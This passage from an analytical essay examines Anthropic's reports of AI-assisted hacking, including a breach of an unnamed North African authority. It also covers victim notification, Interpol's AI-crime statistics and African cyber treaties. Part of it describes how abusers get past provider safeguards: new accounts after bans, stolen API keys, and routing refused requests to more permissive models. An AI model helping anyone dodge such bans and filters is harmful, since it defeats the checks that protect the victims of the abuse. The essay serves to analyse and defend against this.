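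The hackers can also return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down the network that had given it access. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. In a case from Bangladesh, one person producing fake news rotated through 29 accounts.

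A ban's effect depends largely on how quickly Anthropic finds each new account. If a group needs 3 days to regain access after every ban and Anthropic takes 30 days to find the new account, the group is locked out for 3 of every 33 days, or 9% of the time. If Anthropic finds it in 3 days, the group is locked out half the time. The group also has to pay for new accounts and risks revealing more about itself with each one, but it can keep its tools. GTG-20006 could presumably reuse its copies of the "skills" it wrote for Claude Code.

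Anthropic says it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as accounts operated from Russia, where it does not offer its services. This is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but a foreign intelligence service would more easily obtain false papers or recruit someone abroad to open an account.

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, for violations of every kind. That is about 3,800 a day, far too many for investigators to study each one closely and look for victims.

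Stolen access keys make bans even less effective. An API key is a long code that lets a program use an AI model, with the use billed to the key's owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, mixing the requests with those of the legitimate owners. In another case, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. When an attacker uses a stolen key, Anthropic's account data points to an innocent customer, and cutting off the key also interrupts that customer's work. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. It does not report that GTG-20006 used stolen keys.

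A banned group can also switch to another company's model. The virologists' platform automatically sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no account to close. A group that switches may lose some speed or reliability, depending on how good the replacement is.

That loss can be worthwhile. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Its filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher was limited to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help, though the company has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Such filters have an advantage over bans because they apply to requests from every account.

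A ban probably delays an experienced espionage group and adds some cost. It may protect the next victim if it comes at the right moment. At the authority, it could at best have limited what the group did after the theft.

### Did anyone warn the authority?

Anthropic almost certainly knows which organisation the group breached, since it can describe the organisation's function, region and stolen data. It has contacted victims in other cases.

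| Case | What Anthropic says about accounts | What it says about victims |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign, 2025 | Banned as it identified them | Notified "as appropriate" |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Banned | Worked with victims to deal with the threats |
| Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007, 2026 | Banned, with extra monitoring | No mention of a warning |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | General statement that it disrupted every case | No mention of a warning |

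Anthropic does not mention warning the authority or the Southeast Asian government agency from which GTG-10007 took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses. There is no evidence that anyone told the authority. However, the company may have warned both victims without saying so. It may also have told the US government and relied on officials there to pass the message on. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the authority was not told.

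In the Chinese case, Anthropic banned accounts, notified victims and coordinated with authorities over about ten days, while it was still working out the extent of the campaign. It published its findings roughly two months after first detecting the activity. The North African authority may likewise have received a private warning long before September.

An early warning would have been much more useful. If the group stole the data in mid-January and the authority keeps its logs for only 90 days, staff who first learned of the breach from the September report would be almost five months too late to see in them which account the group had used. They could still change every login, but they might never find out how the group got in.

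An emailed warning could have alerted the intruders first, because they controlled the authority's central account server and may have been able to read its staff's email. Staff could also have mistaken an unexpected email from a foreign company about stolen passwords for phishing. A phone call, or a message through another government, would be safer. Even a friendly government can be slow to react to a notice sent to the wrong place, as OpenAI's message to a public mailbox in Australia showed.

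### Who has a duty to tell?

The authority may have its own legal duty to inform a regulator or the people in the records, depending on its country's law and how that law treats state bodies. Because the country has not been named, outsiders cannot tell which rules apply or whether the authority has missed a deadline.

Anthropic presents disclosure as a matter of principle, writing that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services" without citing a law that requires this. It can meet that responsibility by publishing a report that names no victims. Its statements about notifying victims "as appropriate" leave the decision to the company and do not commit it to warning every victim.

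Anthropic seems to think people should know when others have exposed their data. In the same report, it accuses the Chinese AI developer Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests, including sensitive information, to Claude, and says it does not know whether Moonshot told the customers. Readers can likewise ask whether Anthropic told the authority about the breach.

Martin quotes David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works on security at Google, as warning that if nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, "they'll stop". Agranovich also pointed out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. A company that expects bad headlines for reporting misuse has a reason to look less hard for it.

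A legal duty to warn victims could solve that problem, but it would need to cover cases in which the AI company is unsure who the victim is. It would help the authority more than a duty to publish, which would have produced something like the report that already exists.

### The argument over the name

If the people whose records the group took knew that the authority was the victim, they could be more suspicious of a caller who recites their identity number, and they could ask the authority whether their record was stolen. With the same information, journalists and security researchers could check Anthropic's claim.

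There are good reasons to wait before naming the authority. If some of the stolen logins still work, naming it would tell other hackers where to try similar ones. Before shutting the intruders out, its staff may also be watching them to learn how far they got. An American company would also be publicly telling a government that Russia had probably spied on it, when that government might prefer to deal with Moscow in private. Victims could become less willing to cooperate with AI companies if they expected to be named in a report.

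Anthropic does not say which of these reasons, if any, applied. It says it withheld the names of scientists and laboratories in its biology cases because identifying them could expose them to harm. It named Mali's intelligence service as the customer for a surveillance system. But it generally keeps victims anonymous in its hacking cases, so its silence about the authority may be routine.

Naming only the country would be a poor compromise. Even in the smallest country in the region, the stolen data would cover only a small share of the population. Most of the people who worried would have no need to, and those affected would still not know that their data had been stolen.

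The case for withholding the authority's name also gets weaker with time. Once the authority has removed the intruders and replaced its logins, its name is much less useful to other hackers, but the identity numbers remain useful to criminals for decades. If the authority does not know about the breach, keeping its name from the public does not repair its network.

Anthropic could publish the approximate date of the theft and say whether it warned the victim, without naming anyone. Government technology bodies in the region would then know which period to check in their logs, and the public would know whether the authority had a chance to respond. Only the authority can work out whose records were in the stolen data and contact those people directly.

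## What the ISS asks of African governments

In her Institute for Security Studies article, Karen Allen cites the breach as one of several cases in a warning to African governments. The African Union Development Agency counts about 45 governments that run digital systems to improve public services, and Allen expects their exposure to grow as more services move online. AI lets hackers and propagandists work faster and on more targets. Many citizens have little experience with digital technology, and regulators are slow to react. Companies and governments also share information about threats too slowly and informally.

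The breach is good evidence that online services put people at risk. The figure of 45 governments is less informative, because it could include both a country with a few online forms and one with its whole population register online.

The breach is weaker evidence that AI makes attacks faster and larger, because Anthropic has not disclosed what AI did at the authority. Allen mentions hackers who use AI to write tens of thousands of pieces of malicious code, but Anthropic does not report any malware at the authority. The attacks on Taiwan and the Mexican agencies support this part of her argument much better.

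Slow regulation probably made little difference to this breach. A North African law on AI would not have deterred Russian spies from using an American company's model. Stricter rules on how public bodies protect personal data might have helped, but those rules would not need to mention AI.

### The other African cases

Allen takes four more cases from Anthropic's report. In Mali, Claude was part of a surveillance operation that targeted and profiled opposition figures. In the Central African Republic, a network of fake radio stations published AI-generated material, and its operators used Claude to remove formatting that would have revealed this. Another network, which made up news about the Democratic Republic of the Congo or from within it (Allen's wording allows both), published 318 articles on several fake news sites. In Kenya, a domestic campaign ahead of the 2027 elections produced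 tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. One of its false stories was that the opposition was "breaking apart".

Allen bases her warnings about mass surveillance and deceived voters on these cases, not on the breach. Her view that Russia is a key player in influence campaigns in Africa also rests on them, since she names no culprit for the breach. The remedies differ too, because giving every civil servant a hardware key would not stop a fake radio station.

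The Mali case also complicates an appeal to governments to protect their citizens, because the state's own intelligence service was the customer for that surveillance platform.

### What Interpol's 55% measures

Allen writes that, according to Interpol, the international police organisation, 55% of all reported cybercrimes in Africa were AI-enabled, but the research behind the figure probably did not count crimes. She reports Interpol's claim accurately, since Interpol (2026) said in a press release of 3 August that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa".

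The 55% figure comes from a survey described in Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). Interpol sent the survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied, through their police, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. The possible answers on AI were "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". Interpol added the 47% for "occasionally" to the 8% for "frequently" to get 55%.

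The 47% and 8% figures look like percentages of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%. If that is how Interpol calculated them, the survey found that about 20 countries see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the press release.

For example, suppose each of the 36 countries recorded 1,000 cybercrimes, and AI played a part in 50 in each of the 17 countries that answered "occasionally", 500 in each of the 3 that answered "frequently", and none in the rest. AI would then have played a part in 2,350 of 36,000 crimes, or 6.5%, but the survey figure would still have been 55%.

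"AI-enabled" is also vague. Interpol's report refers to cases that involved AI "in some capacity" without defining this further. Its examples include deepfake videos, personalised phishing messages and invented identities that pass a bank's checks. A fraud in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling in one email could count the same as an intrusion that AI agents ran from start to finish.

Respondents may also have been unable to tell whether AI was involved. Interpol reports that only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats and that frontline officers generally have only basic awareness. They could easily miss AI in some cases and wrongly suspect it in others.

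Governments would learn little about espionage even from a precise count of AI-enabled crime. Interpol sorts reported cases into types such as online scams, sextortion, financial fraud and data breaches, with no category for spying. Police learn of fraud because victims notice missing money and complain, but a spy's victims may never notice anything. If the police had learned of the authority's breach, they might have recorded it as an ordinary data breach.

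Interpol's survey may not have covered North Africa. Interpol gives response rates only for Central, East, Southern and West Africa. It surveyed 49 countries, which is how many of Africa's 54 UN member states remain without the five along the coast from Morocco to Egypt. The data is also for 2025, while the period Anthropic's cases cover is mostly in 2026.

Interpol's financial figures have a similar problem. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim was about $5,500 in both years, so nearly all the increase in losses came from the larger number of identified victims. Interpol attributes the increase mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen logins and automated deception. That is plausible, since AI makes it easier to approach more people, but the number would also rise if police identified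 a larger share of victims. Interpol estimates that direct damage in 2025 was at least $5 billion, more than ten times the reported losses, so a small change in the share reported could have a large effect on the totals.

### Would the remedies have helped?

Allen calls for private companies and governments to share intelligence. Justin Hornsby, the company executive she quotes, suggests strict rules on which AI models an organisation's staff may use, and restrictions on access to data.

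A shared warning could have helped the authority if it had arrived while staff could still find the intruders in the logs or shut them out.

But somebody has to receive the message and have the power to act on it. In Interpol's survey, 72% of respondents complained of slow data exchange between agencies. Only 17% of countries had cybercrime units with more than 100 staff, and many units had fewer than 10. Interpol recommends a network of contacts who can exchange digital evidence across borders at any hour, and a regional protocol for sharing technical signs of an attack. A contact list is easy to set up, but someone has to keep it current and answer at night. The list would be most useful if it also covered government technology bodies, because a police unit may not be able to disable a ministry's logins.

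Relations between companies and governments may be getting worse. Interpol found that 44% of countries reported improvement in their work with private companies, down from 89% in earlier assessments, though the other 56% may include countries where nothing changed. Allen suggests that the Pentagon's recent boycott of Anthropic may be a sign of reluctance on both sides. The boycott is weak evidence about Africa, because a government can refuse to buy a company's product and still accept its warning about a stolen password.

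Rules on staff use of AI would probably not have prevented this breach. The hackers had their own access to Claude, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at the authority used AI. Such rules help prevent staff from disclosing data themselves. A clerk who pastes 200 identity records into a chatbot to tidy the addresses has sent them to an outside company, which may pass them on, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. A ministry that gives an agent access to its files also needs to decide what the agent may read and where it may send the results.

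A strict ban could make the leak worse if staff respond by using chatbots on their own phones, where the ministry can't see what they enter. An approved tool with clear limits would be safer for work that staff will want to do anyway.

Limits on data access are the most relevant of the three to what happened at the authority. Hornsby's suggestion is brief, and Allen does not explain whether Hornsby meant access by staff, AI tools or both. Any of these limits could reduce how much data an intruder can reach with one stolen login, provided that an intruder who controls the central account server cannot lift them.

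### South Africa's missing coordination centre

About a decade ago, South Africa's government promised a state-led Cybersecurity Co-ordination Centre in its National Cybersecurity Policy Framework. Allen reports that the centre "has not materialised". Banks and branches of government may exchange warnings informally, but systematic sharing remains slow.

Informal sharing can work well between people who know each other. If a security manager at a bank sees a suspicious server address, she may ring a former colleague at the treasury, who blocks it that afternoon. But she knows nobody at the department of health, so it gets no warning, and the arrangement ends when her colleague changes jobs. A coordination centre would send the address to every department and could track which ones had acted on it.

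Allen describes South Africa as the continent's leader in home-grown AI innovation, so a lack of technical talent is unlikely to fully explain the delay. Interpol counts Southern Africa's regulatory frameworks among the most mature on the continent and blames the region's difficulties on implementation, including poor sharing of threat information between national response teams and private companies. Neither source explains why this centre was delayed.

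A new private-sector body, the Africa Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, may fill some of the gap by collecting warnings and circulating them among companies that choose to take part. But a private centre normally cannot make a ministry reset its passwords, and ministries may hesitate to report their own breaches to a group of companies.

The delayed centre in South Africa is only one example, and North African countries have different institutions. But it suggests that a government can have a written policy and still have nobody to handle reports of an incident.

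### What the treaties could do about a spy

African governments can also cooperate through treaties. The African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The Malabo Convention took effect only in June 2023, after 15 countries had ratified it.

Ratification binds a country, while a signature shows support but usually leaves the main obligations for later. The African Union's (2024) status list, dated 8 July, shows 16 ratifications among 55 members. The trade site AlgeriaTech still reported 16 in early 2026, while the advocacy group Youth Democracy Cohort reports 20 for the same year. The lower figure is better supported because it matches the official list.

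The United Nations has a newer and much broader treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025. By October 2026 it had 95 signatories but only three ratifications, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). It is not yet binding because it enters into force 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*.

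An older treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, is already in force and open to countries outside Europe. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June.

| Country | Malabo Convention (official list, July 2024) | UN convention (October 2026) | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
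| Algeria | Not signed | Signed, not ratified | Not a party |
| Egypt | Not signed | Signed, not ratified | Not a party |
| Libya | Not signed | Signed, not ratified | Not a party |
| Morocco | Not signed | Signed, not ratified | Party since 2018 |
| Tunisia | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Party since 2024 |

Mauritania, which some definitions place in North Africa, ratified the Malabo Convention in 2023 but has not signed the UN convention. A second AlgeriaTech article, from the first half of 2026, treats Algeria's ratification of the Malabo Convention as still to come.

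The Malabo Convention could be useful before a theft. It requires member countries to set up data protection authorities and ensure that data is handled securely, according to Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*. A training presentation by Diplo (2024), an organisation that teaches digital diplomacy, lists confidentiality and security among the duties of whoever controls personal data. If the authority's country had been a party, a regulator could have used these duties to demand better protection for the records. But a regulator has to enforce such duties, and AlgeriaTech says public enforcement of Algeria's own data protection law remains limited, although the law as written matches those of the continent's leaders.

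The Malabo Convention would offer little against a Russian agency after the theft. It provides for countries to help each other investigate, but only African Union members can join. Its parties could help trace a server rented in Ghana, for instance, but could not oblige Russia to do anything.

Russia signed the UN convention, which it had proposed in 2017. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* lists Algeria as chair of the negotiations and Egypt and Russia among the vice-chairs. Once in force, the treaty would require its parties to make hacking a crime, exchange electronic evidence and cooperate on extradition. This could work against a fraudster whom no government wants to protect. In a case of Russian espionage, a North African prosecutor would have to ask the Russian state for evidence against its own spies. Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

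Evidence would be easier to get from the United States, where Anthropic is based. The affected government would first have to know that it was the victim, but its investigators might then ask the US government for help in obtaining Anthropic's records of the group's activity. The United States has not signed the UN convention, but it is a party to the Budapest Convention, as are Morocco and Tunisia. If the authority is in either of those countries, its government can already use that treaty to make the request. The other three countries would have to rely on separate agreements or goodwill.

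Espionage between states is mainly a matter for diplomacy. The African Union has adopted a Common African Position on how international law applies to computer networks. *The Digital Scramble for Africa*, an article from the Italian university Luiss, says that under this position, entering a computer system in another country without consent violates that country's sovereignty, even if the operation does little damage. Russia is not bound by a position that African governments took, and many states spy on each other without accepting that they are breaking international law, so the article goes too far when it concludes that the position prohibits stronger states from spying on African networks. An African government that was spied on could still base a protest on the position, and other African governments would be more likely to support it.

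Differences in national law are another obstacle. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) points out that African countries define cybercrime differently and have different standards for evidence and for intercepting communications. A court in one country may therefore reject a log file that a court in another would accept.

### Preparation before more treaties

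In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that the continent has enough legal frameworks and that its institutions need practice working together. The proposed model for this practice is Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated systems in 2026. Participants in an African version could rehearse their response to an attack on a power network or mobile money service, or to the compromise of a government identity system.

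The last of these is close to what happened at the authority. An exercise could start with a vague warning from a foreign company and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can lock the stolen account. That would quickly expose an outdated contact list. Organisers could build on the joint drill that Interpol and the UN's telecommunications agency held in Brazzaville in July 2025.

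Skweyiya-Gushu cites Serengeti 2.0, an Interpol-led operation, as evidence that cooperation works, with 1,209 arrests and $97.4 million recovered. Interpol's 2026 report lists only 120 arrests. Either way, the operation targeted criminals whom police could reach, so it is better evidence that cooperation works against fraud than against foreign spies.

Others would start with the systems. CircleID's *Why Africa's Cybersecurity Problem Has Nothing to Do with Hackers* argues that poor structures and decisions create weaknesses long before an attack. Interpol's data supports this. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities in Africa in 2025. The most targeted systems included unpatched routers and vulnerable VPNs, and the flaws were publicly known. Interpol also traces the exposure of 500,000 records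 at Namibia's national telecoms company to an administration page open to the internet.

For the authority, this argument is persuasive. Stronger logins and better-separated administrator accounts would have helped whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack. An office with two security specialists has to choose what they do first, and if they spend six months on an AI policy, a shared administrator password may stay in use during that time. The speed of AI agents strengthens the case for defences that work without anyone watching, but most of those defences don't need an AI-specific law.

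Algeria has taken an organisational step of this kind. A presidential decree of January 2026 requires every public body to set up a cybersecurity unit that is separate from its IT department and reports to the head of the institution, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Algeria Adopts New Cybersecurity Framework as Digital Risks Rise*. An IT manager who has to keep services running may be tempted to postpone a disruptive repair, and a separate unit can object. The decree's effect will depend on whether the units get staff and money. The decree does not indicate that Algeria was the country breached.

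### The danger of giving governments more data

Measures against hackers can also give governments more power over their own citizens. Interpol recommends budgeting for IMSI catchers, which can locate people through their mobile phones, and requiring telecoms and financial technology companies to retain data for fraud investigations. Police can use both to catch fraudsters, but a government like Mali's could also use them to find out who attended a protest.

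Human rights groups and technology companies have raised similar objections to the UN convention, criticising its broad definition of cybercrime and the freedom it leaves each government to decide on safeguards. *AI security risk in Africa*, Timcke's policy brief for the think tank Research ICT Africa, lists surveillance overreach as a risk alongside attacks on infrastructure and AI-generated misinformation.

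The Malabo Convention may be better in this respect because it covers data protection as well as crime. Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged governments to ratify it partly to curb unchecked digital surveillance, according to allAfrica's *Gambia*. Ratification would give courts and campaigners a treaty to cite, although a government that ignores its own privacy laws may ignore the treaty too.

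Retained data also creates a security problem. If a government makes a phone company keep two years of location records instead of three months, a hacker who breaks in gets eight times as many.

Governments can avoid much of this danger by sharing only what a defender needs. Technical indicators like those Anthropic published contain little or nothing about ordinary citizens. Warning the authority would have required only such indicators and the name of the stolen account, with no need to copy the identity records or give the government new power to read its citizens' messages.
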